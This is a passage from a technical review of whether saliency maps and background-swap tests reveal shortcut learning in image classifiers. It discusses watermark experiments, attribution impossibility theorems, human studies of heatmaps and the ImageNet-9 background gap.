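They measured similarity with SSIM and suggest treating scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Unrelated natural images score below 0.005, so even a "weak" score is far above chance.

### Cats, dogs and a watermark

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether saliency maps distinguish a cue the model learned from one that is merely conspicuous. They had in mind a well-known case in which a saliency map led researchers to a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses.

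They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions. In the first, a pale, translucent watermark covered part of the upper image in 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. In the second, it appeared on half of the photographs of each animal. The third had no watermarks. For each version, they trained small convolutional networks on five random splits of the data, with five starting points per split, then tested every network on all three kinds of test set. The scores below are AUROC values, the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen dog a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat. Guessing gives 0.5.

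| Watermarks in training | Tested with 80% of dogs, 20% of cats marked | Tested with half of each marked | Tested with none marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first group's score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the class, which shows that these networks had learned it as a cue. The second group did equally well on all three test sets.

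The researchers made maps for 1,440 test photographs, each with and without the watermark. They used five methods:

- integrated gradients
- Gradient SHAP, a close relative of integrated gradients
- deconvolution, a forerunner of Guided Backprop
- two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer

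For each map, they divided the average pixel score in the watermarked area by the average pixel score in the whole image. A ratio of 2 means that the area's share of the total score was twice its share of the image. They computed the same ratio for an edge filter and for the image's brightness, neither of which involves a network. The averages for the cat photographs were as follows:

| Method | Watermark was a cue | Watermark on half of each class | Watermark new to the network | Same photographs without watermark |
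|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 1.06 to 1.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 1.03 to 1.17 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 1.03 to 1.16 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 1.08 to 1.19 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 0.99 to 1.13 |
| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.07 |
| Image brightness | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.97 |

Adding the watermark raised the ratio for every method, whatever the network had learned. With integrated gradients, networks that had no reason to use the watermark as a cue averaged 1.72, so a ratio of 1.9 would not by itself show that a network used it. The highest ratios came from networks trained without watermarks, and an edge filter would have highlighted the same area.

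Across all the networks, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% (deconvolution) to 67% (LRP-ε) of the variance in the ratio. Whether the watermark had been a cue or had appeared equally on both classes explained 2 to 3%. This figure is low partly because it includes the photographs without a watermark, whose ratios hardly differed between the networks. Among the watermarked photographs alone, the published means and standard errors imply that the watermark's role explained about 11 or 12% of the variance for integrated gradients and about 20% for LRP-αβ. The maps therefore contain some information about what the network learned, which a careful comparison of matched models could detect, but a single map is of little use for this purpose.

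Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour encoding, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white, and trained new networks. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks classified them about equally well. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area a lower ratio with the watermark than without it. Integrated gradients did the same, except in the networks that had never seen a watermark, where the researchers saw no clear shift. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the area a higher ratio with the watermark than without it.

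The multiplication in integrated gradients probably explains much of this reversal. With a reference of zero, the method multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. A bright pixel with the value 0.9 in the usual encoding has the value 0.1 in the reversed one, so the same gradient would give a score nine times smaller. Zero also stands for white in the reversed encoding, so the method compares the photograph with a white image instead of a black one. LRP-ε behaves similarly because, in networks of this kind, it roughly multiplies each pixel by its gradient.

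A second experiment, using 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, gave similar results for brightness. When animals were often dark and vehicles often bright in the training data, the networks' AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 once the link between brightness and class was gone. But for every method except deconvolution, the maps gave more weight to lightness in brighter photographs, whether or not the network had learned lightness as a cue.

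### How far the watermark result reaches

Clark and colleagues conclude that saliency maps depend far more on conspicuous structures in the test image than on what the model learned. That is largely right for the five methods and small networks they tried, but several features of the experiment limit the conclusion.

Grad-CAM was not among the five methods. It multiplies gradients by activations rather than pixel values, so the colour encoding can't affect it as directly. Activations may be large wherever the picture has strong edges, though, so Grad-CAM could have a similar weakness. The published figures can't settle this, but repeating the experiment with Grad-CAM would be easy.

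The researchers also took the absolute value of every score, which removes the difference between evidence for "dog" and evidence against it. The watermark might get consistently positive scores for "dog" in a network that has learned it as a cue, and a mixture of positive and negative scores in one that has not. Without the signs, the two maps would look alike. This is a serious possibility because, in the earlier results on integrated gradients, the signs changed with the weights while the visible outline did not.

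A watermark may affect a network's output even if the network never saw one in training. The networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean photographs but 0.87 when half of the test photographs had a watermark, so some of the heat on the watermark in their saliency maps may have been correct. Separating correct heat from false alarms would require comparing each map with the change in that photograph's logits when the watermark is added. Clark and colleagues report only the networks' scores on whole test sets.

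Even with this limitation, the usual reading of a heatmap is wrong here. The heat on the watermark was either false or a reaction to something unfamiliar, and neither means that the network had learned the watermark as a cue. The same problem arises when someone replaces the calm pond behind a bird with a forest full of branches. The new background has more edges, so a method that responds to edges will show more heat there, and the network may also react to the unusual combination of bird and scenery. Running an edge filter over both versions of the photograph shows how much extra heat to expect from the picture alone.

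### Inputs that help without predicting the label

A network can also classify better by using an input that, on its own, is unrelated to the label. Statisticians call such an input a *suppressor variable*. Suppose a classifier distinguishes pale birds from dark ones using two numbers, the brightness of the bird in the photograph and the brightness of the background. The bird's brightness is the paleness of its plumage plus the strength of the light, while the background's brightness depends only on the light. The four combinations of pale or dark bird and strong or weak light are equally common.

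| Plumage | Light | Bird brightness | Background brightness | Bird minus background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark (0) | Dim (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dark (0) | Strong (1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pale (1) | Dim (0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pale (1) | Strong (1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The background alone is useless, since dark and pale birds appear equally often in dim and strong light. The bird's brightness alone gives at most 75% accuracy, because a value of 1 could mean either kind of bird. Subtracting the background's brightness from the bird's gives the right answer every time. The best classifier therefore relies on the background as well as the bird, and an accurate saliency map should give the background a high score.

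In the watermark experiment, the networks trained with the watermark on half of each class might have used it in this way. The watermark was translucent, so a network could detect it and correct for it to recover the fur underneath. Clark and colleagues regard heat on a suppressor as a defect, because they want saliency maps to mark inputs that are statistically associated with the label. But a map meant to show what a network relies on should mark any suppressor the network uses, so a marked feature is not necessarily a shortcut.

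Changing the background doesn't resolve the ambiguity either. If the bird's brightness stays at 1 while the background goes from 0 to 1, the classifier switches from "pale" to "dark", as a classifier with a shortcut might. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher also has to check whether the background predicts the label in the training data. Clark and colleagues point to earlier work that tests both what the model uses and whether each input is itself associated with the label.

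### Limits that no attribution method of a certain kind can escape

The evidence so far comes from particular methods and networks. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores for all the inputs add up to the model's output for the image minus the model's average output over a set of reference images. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method from game theory, have both properties.

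The theorem concerns questions such as whether the output would change if one input changed slightly. It states that no rule for answering them from the scores alone can do better than random guessing in the worst case. Here is an example with a single pixel that has a value of 0.8 and a reference value of 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.7 | Output at 0.8 | Output at 0.9 | Pixel's score |
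|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |

With only one pixel, completeness means that the pixel's score must equal the output at 0.8 minus the output at 0. Models A and B therefore get the same score, although a small change in the pixel has no effect on A and a large effect on B. Model C gets a score of zero, which suggests that the pixel doesn't matter, yet its output changes whenever the pixel does. The score depends on how the model behaves at the distant reference value, which may be unrelated to how it behaves near the actual image.

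The proof assumes that the input can vary over a range around its current value and that the reference images include values outside the small neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the model belongs to a class rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with many different piecewise linear behaviours elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks with the usual activation function, which sets negative values to zero, satisfy this second assumption, but linear models do not.

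"Random guessing" here describes the worst case over all models in the class. Training may rarely produce networks like B or C, so the theorem doesn't show that integrated gradients is useless on a typical image classifier. But Bilodeau and colleagues also report average-case failures, in theory for a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets, some of which contain images. A researcher who wants to defend such a map therefore has to explain which property of the network makes the scores reliable.

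The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, which correctly describe very small changes. It also doesn't cover the usual Grad-CAM map, which isn't complete because it drops the negative values. It doesn't apply to the signed map for ResNet-50 either, because the step from activation maps to logit is linear.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs, such as waterbirds and water, can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Equally accurate networks can depend on such inputs in different proportions. One network might rely mainly on the bird and another mainly on the water, so a ranking that is faithful to each network will change between them. A map from one trained network is therefore weak evidence about other networks trained on the same data.

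Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the much simpler approach of defining the question precisely and then running the model many times on altered inputs, which measures reliance directly.

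## Whether people can find a background shortcut by looking at saliency maps

Despite these faults, researchers have used saliency maps to find real shortcuts. In the best-known cases, someone noticed that the map highlighted an unexpected part of the image and guessed what the classifier was using, and evidence from outside the map confirmed the guess.

### Wolves, horses and chest X-rays

In *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky in snow.

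The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered again after seeing maps made with LIME, which hides different combinations of image segments and estimates how much each one contributes to the prediction. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

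The maps clearly helped, although the study had no group that took a second look without them. The two mistakes were also strong clues, and 12 students had worked out the answer from the predictions alone. The researchers could establish without the maps that the classifier relied on snow, because they had built the shortcut in and, on 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light area at the bottom.

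*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a real shortcut discovered using heatmaps. An older type of image classifier recognised horses well on a standard benchmark, but its heatmaps for some horses highlighted a line of text in the corner, a source tag that appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it classified the picture as a horse.

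DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found a similar fault in networks that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*). Saliency maps highlighted the laterality markers, which are letters that mark the patient's left or right side. When the researchers swapped the markers between X-rays of patients with and without Covid-19, the networks' scores shifted. The networks also did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals, but the researchers could not have identified the markers from that result alone.

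Such edits are needed because a plausible suspicion can be wrong. *DDxBasis* (2026) describes a chest X-ray classifier suspected of using the rotation of the film, which leaves black corners in the image. The researchers compared the classifier's AUROC when the rotation favoured the right diagnosis and when it favoured the wrong one. The gap was 0.046, just under the limit of 0.05 they had set before seeing any results. After they filled in the black corners, the gap was about the same, at 0.051. The classifier was therefore not using the corners, and the small gap came from something else in those films. The same comparison gave a gap of 0.225 for the position from which the X-ray was taken, which the classifier did use.

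### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

Someone who looks at heatmaps one at a time can miss a shortcut that only some photographs contain. If a fifth of the horse photographs have a tag, there is a 33% chance that five picked at random all lack it. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore grouped heatmaps by similarity, a procedure they called spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) explains how SpRAy works and tests it with scarce data.

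SpRAy treats each heatmap as a list of numbers, *h*<sub>i</sub> for image *i*, and computes a similarity for each pair. One option is the same bell curve that t-SNE uses:

*s*<sub>ij</sub> = exp(−‖*h*<sub>i</sub> − *h*<sub>j</sub>‖² / 2σ²)

It keeps the similarities between near neighbours and sets the rest to zero. If *S* is the table of similarities and *D* is a diagonal matrix holding the sum of each row, the next step is to compute

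*L* = *I* − *D*<sup>−1</sup>*S*

and find the eigenvectors of *L* with the smallest eigenvalues. These eigenvectors give each heatmap a few coordinates, and an ordinary clustering method then groups the heatmaps.

An example with four heatmaps shows why this works. Suppose the first two highlight the tag and the last two highlight the horse, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0 between pairs. Every row of *S* then sums to 1, and *L* has two eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of zero, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Each heatmap's coordinates are its entries in these two eigenvectors, so the first two heatmaps are at (1, 0) and the last two are at (0, 1).

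Delzer and Bender illustrate the method on handwritten digits. They coloured half of the zeros red and left all the other digits white. The heatmaps for the zeros formed two groups, one for zeros the network recognised by colour and one for those it recognised by shape. They displayed the groups in a t-SNE plot, so the width of the gap between them means little.

Delzer and Bender found that the method worked less well when the cues were complex or when very few images broke the link between cue and label. Natural backgrounds may be especially difficult because the formula compares heatmaps position by position. A tag that is always in the same corner produces heatmaps that overlap, but ponds differ in shape and position from one photograph to the next. Shrinking the heatmaps first, or using relevance scores from a deeper layer, can help. Someone still has to look at each group and work out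 what its members have in common.

Delzer and Bender also compared ways of correcting a network once the shortcut is known. Methods that used explanations generally worked better than those that did not. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds minimally altered images to the training data, was the most consistent. Several of the other methods depend on identifying which images contain the cue, so a mistake by SpRAy carries over into the correction.

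### When nobody knows what to look for

A tag in a corner is easy to spot, especially for someone who already suspects it. Adebayo and colleagues used their networks with a planted tag, stripe or background blur to test whether saliency maps also reveal a shortcut that the reader doesn't expect. In the hand X-rays, which the networks sorted into five age groups, the tag appeared only on images from prepubescent children.

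The researchers already knew which networks relied on the cue because they had measured each network's *spurious score*, the share of images that the network switched to the cue's class when the cue was added. This score separated the reliant networks from the normal ones without any saliency map.

They tested four methods: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, Guided Backprop and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients from 50 slightly noisy copies of the image. They did not test Grad-CAM. They measured each map's similarity (SSIM) to an ideal map that marks only the cue. All the images in this table contain the cue.

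| Method | Hands, tag: reliant | Hands, tag: normal | Dogs, tag: reliant | Dogs, tag: normal | Hands, blur: reliant | Dogs, blur: reliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.35 |

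The saliency maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it for normal networks, which ignored it. On the dog photographs, the maps of the two kinds of network were hard to tell apart. With the plain gradient, the normal networks' maps were even slightly closer to the ideal than those of the reliant networks. A highlighted tag on a dog photograph was therefore weak evidence that the network used it.

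Blurred backgrounds gave much lower scores, between 0.13 and 0.35 across the hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dogs. This cue is the most like ordinary scenery, since it fills the space around the object and has no outline of its own. The result is less certain than the one for the tag, because another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays, and the paper does not explain the difference. SSIM may also underrate the maps here, since a gradient map with thin marks scattered across the background would look very different from an ideal map that fills it evenly, even if both marked the same region.

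Someone who doesn't know about the tag may only look at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore also compared the maps of networks that relied on the tag with those of normal networks on untagged images. For every method except Guided Backprop, the similarity in the tag experiments was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak on their scale, so the maps did differ. But a person auditing one network has no normal network to compare it with, and a difference between two maps does not show that the tag caused it. The figures also need a baseline, because the maps of two normal networks trained from different starting points might differ almost as much.

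### What 200 people made of the maps

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to judge dog-breed classifiers. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave their reasons. The researchers warned one group, but not the other, that the classifier might rely on irrelevant cues.

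Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or the results of TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. A control group saw only the predictions. The median ratings were as follows:

| Shown to participants | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warned | Reliant model, no warning | Reliant model, warned |
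|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The researchers conclude that without a warning no method led participants to reject the reliant model, and that with a warning only TCAV did. That is fair if rejection means a rating below the midpoint. But participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the reliant model a median rating of 3, compared with a median of 4 from those who saw only predictions. The maps seem to have made people doubtful without convincing them that something was wrong.

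To use TCAV, someone has to think of the tag first and collect images that contain it, so its success doesn't show that people can discover a shortcut with it. The researchers also tried a version that finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tested, and it was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

The participants saw SmoothGrad maps, so their ratings don't apply directly to Grad-CAM, whose smooth patches of colour are easier to read than SmoothGrad's fine speckle. Easier maps might help people find a shortcut or make them more confident in a wrong conclusion. A recommendation is also only an indirect measure of whether a participant found the shortcut, since they might spot it and still consider the classifier good enough.

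Adebayo and colleagues summarise earlier studies with similar findings. Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) found that heatmaps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but gave them little help predicting its answers on new images. Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found that heatmaps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images.

### Information that a person may not see

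Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), where they argued that explanations often contain a good deal of information about shortcuts, even when the cue is unknown. They measured this by training a second classifier to tell whether an explanation came from a network that relied on a shortcut or from a normal one. The second classifier's accuracy is the explainer divergence score, and guessing gives 0.5.

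For each of three cues (a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole image), the researchers trained 100 networks that relied on the cue and 100 normal ones to recognise simple computer-generated shapes. They trained the second classifier on the explanations of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the remaining 30 of each.

With heatmaps from integrated gradients, it was right 72% to 83% of the time on flat shapes and almost always on three-dimensional ones. Its accuracy was at least 98% even on images of three-dimensional shapes that had no cue and did not belong to the cue's class, although Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in the heatmaps of these images that would have alerted a person.

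They also criticise the use of SSIM, based on a toy example that compared perfect heatmaps with pure noise. The perfect heatmaps had a similarity of 1.000 to the ideal map and the noise had 0.965, so SSIM barely distinguished them. The new score was 0.823 for the perfect heatmaps and 0.512 for the noise. Adebayo and colleagues had reported similarities close to zero for random images, so the two groups probably scaled their maps differently. An SSIM value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a useless map would have scored.

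This rebuts the claim that the maps contain no warning of an unknown shortcut, but not the claim about people, because the study had no human participants. It instead used a classifier trained on explanations of known origin from 140 networks built for the purpose. A person auditing a single network has no such training. Cardozo and colleagues say that the information is often imperceptible to human users, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

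The second classifier may not have been detecting reliance, either. The normal networks were trained on clean images, so they had never seen the cue. Training on altered images may leave other traces in a heatmap, and the second classifier could have detected those instead. Testing it on a third set of networks, trained with the cue spread equally over all classes, would show whether it can distinguish networks that rely on the cue from networks that have only seen it.

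### A cue that is missing from the photograph

A heatmap covers only the image it explains, so it can mislead when the network makes a mistake because something is missing from that image. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the sheep photographs in the training set. The test photographs had no square, and the network often labelled sheep as cows. For one of these mistakes, the Grad-CAM map mainly highlighted the sheep. A reader might have concluded that the network had misjudged the animal's shape or wool, when it had learned to expect a red square.

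Bacha and George found the square by going back to the training images. For the test image and each training image, they computed the gradient of the loss (a measure of the network's error) with respect to the network's weights, and took the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

influence = cos(∇<sub>θ</sub>ℓ<sub>train</sub>, ∇<sub>θ</sub>ℓ<sub>test</sub>)

A value near 1 means a small training step that reduces the error on the training image would also reduce it on the test image. The most influential training images showed sheep with the red square. The researchers then computed how sensitive this influence was to each pixel of the training image, and the resulting map highlighted the square.

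The comparison with Grad-CAM rests on a single photograph, and an exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gave a different result. The exercise used a network trained on images in which a marker appeared on one class. On images without the marker, the peak of the Grad-CAM map still fell on the marker's usual place 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a plain saliency map. A map can sometimes highlight the place where a cue is missing because a network can respond to the cue's absence.

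Saliency maps help people find a background shortcut only if the cue has a usual place in the image. If a network labels a duck on a lawn "landbird" because there is no water, the map can't highlight the missing water. If the map highlights the grass, it would look the same as a map from a network that had learned to associate grass with landbirds. Looking at the training photographs would be more informative, since nearly all the ducks in them are on water.

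### Heat on the object, heat on the background

Many readers assume that a classifier is working properly if the heatmap highlights the object, and that it has learned a shortcut if the heatmap highlights the background. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* that nobody had tested this assumption systematically. Real photographs are poorly suited to such a test because scenery, viewpoint and object type vary together, and it is often debatable whether a correlation is spurious.

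The researchers therefore rendered six datasets of artificial photographs showing 82 kinds of German traffic sign. In three datasets, each sign appeared in its most likely surroundings, so a warning about wild animals stood in the countryside and a warning about children stood in a town. In the other three, the surroundings were random. Each group of three had one dataset in which the camera faced the sign directly, one in which its angle varied moderately and one in which its angle varied a lot. Each dataset had 500 training and 600 test images per sign, and the researchers trained a ResNet-50 and two newer convolutional networks on each dataset.

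The design separates several reasons why a network might use pixels outside the sign. The network might use the surroundings as a clue to the type of sign, which the rule is meant to detect. It might also use the area around the border to estimate how the camera angle has distorted the sign, or to tell a triangle from a circle, since finding an edge requires pixels on both sides of it. Recognising a triangle by its edges is a sound way to classify a traffic sign, but it can make the saliency map highlight the background.

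Sielemann and colleagues conclude that the importance of the background can be a sign of complex properties of the training data and the task, "not purely of learning quality". A large share of saliency on the background therefore isn't enough to show that a network has learned poorly. For birds, saliency in a narrow band around the outline should be counted separately from saliency on distant water, because only the distant water is clearly background.

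A heatmap focused on the object also doesn't rule out reliance on the background. *Lost in Context* (2024) shows a heatmap that focuses on a sofa, although the photograph's lakeside setting influences the prediction. One likely reason, covered in earlier sections, is that a heatmap cell drawn over the object also responds to pixels around it.

Training can improve where a network's saliency maps fall without making it a better classifier, which casts doubt on the rule. *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used boxes drawn around birds to guide a network's internal features. The network's Grad-CAM maps then located the birds much better, with a score of 0.715 instead of 0.584, but its accuracy was still about 75%. The test used ordinary photographs, so the network's reliance on the background could have changed without affecting its accuracy.

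*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) measured reliance more directly, by comparing a network's accuracy when only the object was visible with its accuracy when only the shortcut was visible. It tested several ways of steering a network's explanations during training. One clearly shifted the network towards the object when the shortcut was a patch or a background that closely predicted the label. The others had less consistent effects, and colour shortcuts were harder to remove. A network trained to have good explanations can therefore still depend on the wrong cue.

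### Choosing and reading the maps

Most papers print only a few heatmaps, and how they were chosen matters as much as what they show. Suppose a network does not rely on the background, but 5% of its maps have strong heat there. In a set of 200 photographs, about ten maps would look like evidence of a shortcut, which is enough to fill a figure. A researcher could choose these maps without meaning to mislead anyone, because odd-looking maps attract attention.

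The researcher should therefore draw the images at random from the test set before anyone sees a map. The number needed depends on how rare the problem might be. If the maps highlight the scenery in 5% of photographs, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one such photograph. The researcher should also fix the class, the layer, the colour scale and the amount of background highlighting that will count as notable in advance, because otherwise it is easy to settle on the settings that give the most convincing picture.

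The sample needs images with and without the suspected cue. For water and waterbirds, that means waterbirds and landbirds, each on both water and land backgrounds. If some of these four combinations are rare, a separate random sample should be drawn from each. The maps should explain the class that the cue is supposed to favour, as Adebayo and colleagues advise for confirming a visible cue. Here, that means making the map for "waterbird" even when the bird is a sparrow. If the water is highlighted just as strongly in the map for "landbird", the highlighting isn't specific evidence for "waterbird".

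The person who reads the maps should not know which answer the researcher expects. With matched models, the researcher can show the reader two maps of the same photograph in random order, one from a network that relies on the background and one from a network that does not, and ask which is which. Someone who guesses on 20 pairs has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. The pairs should come from several networks of each kind, because a reader might otherwise learn to recognise the quirks of one network.

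If there is only one network, the researcher can mix decoy maps in with the real ones. An edge filter's output, averaged over the same 7 by 7 grid and coloured the same way, looks much like a Grad-CAM map but contains nothing a network has learned. If readers find "reliance on the background" in the decoys as often as in the real maps, their judgements reflect the photographs. The 2026 experiment with watermarked cats and dogs suggests that this could easily happen.

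All the maps in the sample belong in an appendix or an online archive. If the main text has room for only a few, researchers can choose them at random or by a rule fixed in advance. Liang and colleagues used such a rule for one of their examples, a chest X-ray. They showed the image with the median improvement out of 491 eligible ones, so that readers would not see a best case. In that image, the share of heat inside the radiologist's box rose from 0.23 to 0.40.

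Before anyone swaps the backgrounds, readers can also list the photographs for which they expect the classifier's score to change most. If those scores change no more than the others, the maps have not helped the readers find what the classifier relies on.

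## Changing the background and measuring the prediction

The most direct test of whether a classifier relies on the background is to change only the background and run the classifier again. The researcher doesn't have to choose a layer, a perplexity or a colour scale, but it is hard to edit the background without changing anything else in the image.

### How to run the test

The test needs photographs with a reliable outline of each object. Outlines drawn by people are the most accurate, but software can make rougher ones from a box around the object. The researcher cuts out the object and pastes it, at the same size and in the same position, onto two new backgrounds, one from another photograph of the same class and one from a photograph of a random class. For example, the researcher might paste a duck onto the pond from another duck photograph and onto the street from a photograph of a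 bus.

The same-class version is the control. Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and mismatched lighting, which can lower accuracy whatever the new background shows. Both versions have these faults, so comparing them with each other, rather than with the unedited original, largely cancels their effect.

The researcher runs both versions of each image through the classifier and records the predicted class, whether it is correct, and the margin of the correct class. The *background gap* is the accuracy with same-class backgrounds minus the accuracy with random backgrounds.

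*Inference Dynamics* (2026) keeps a pair of images only if both show the same object in the same place. Pairs matched by class alone would show different birds as well as different backgrounds. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) tests networks with 1,000 ImageNet classes on nine broad classes, so it adds up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes within each broad one. If a new background only makes the network confuse two species of bird, the score for "bird" stays the same.

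### The background gap on ImageNet-9

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) introduced the background gap in *Noise or Signal*. They built a dataset called ImageNet-9 by sorting part of ImageNet into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 450 test images per class. They cut out the objects with GrabCut, a program that finds an object's outline within a box, and removed badly cut test images by hand. They then made seven altered versions of the dataset.

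| Image set | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From another image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From an image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From an image of the next class in the list |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Covered with copies of a strip of background | Unchanged |

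The next table shows how five ResNet-50 networks did on three of the sets. They differ only in their training images.

| Trained on | Original images | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| A larger nine-class set | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |
| Original ImageNet-9 images | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 20.2 |
| Mixed-Same | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% | 23.0 |
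| Mixed-Rand | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | −0.2 |

The network trained on the original ImageNet-9 images lost 32 points of accuracy when random backgrounds replaced the original ones. It lost 12 points even when the new backgrounds came from images of the same class, so only the other 20 are clear evidence that the background's class affects its predictions. Some of the 12 may also be due to scenery, because the classes are so broad that a "same-class" background can put an ostrich on the open sea.

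The networks trained on Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand both learned from pasted objects with rough edges, but the background predicted the label only in Mixed-Same. The Mixed-Same network had a gap of 23.0 points, and the Mixed-Rand network had none. This is good evidence that the gap measures reliance on the background rather than a reaction to the editing. The two networks were about equally accurate on original images (75.0% and 73.2%), so ignoring the background lowered accuracy only slightly here. Both fell well short of the 86.0% reached by the network trained on original images, probably because their training included no unedited images.

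The gap was 13 to 22 points for five networks of different architectures trained on the larger nine-class set, and 6 to 14 points for five trained on ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference. Training on finer classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more images of the same classes had no noticeable effect.

They also trained networks on backgrounds alone, and these reached about 40 to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. This shows how much the background reveals about the class, but an ordinary classifier might not use that information. To test whether it does, the researchers gave ordinary networks the images in which background covered the object. The network trained on original ImageNet-9 images got 40.5% right, and those trained on all of ImageNet got 12 to 21%. These figures only show what a network does when the object is missing.

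The paper also reports that for 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier predict the background's class. This is a worst case over a large collection of backgrounds, and most of them would mislead the classifier far less often. Xiao and colleagues estimate that a network needed the background for about 35% of the images, those it classified correctly in the original and incorrectly on a random background. That comparison leaves out the same-class control, so the 35% includes failures caused by the editing.

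### Newer networks

Background gaps still appear in recent networks. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares three ways of training a vision transformer on images and captions. For each network, the researchers trained a new head on the original ImageNet-9 images and left the features unchanged. Subtracting the published accuracies gives background gaps of 11.1, 11.3 and 12.1 points. Because the heads learned from images in which scenery predicts the label, some of the reliance on the background may come from the head rather than the features.

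The paper reports the drop from original to random backgrounds, which is smallest for its own method, at 17.2 points against 18.1 and 18.7. By the background gap, the existing method SigLIP is ahead by 0.2 points. That difference is too small to be meaningful with about 4,000 test images, but the change in ranking shows why the control matters.

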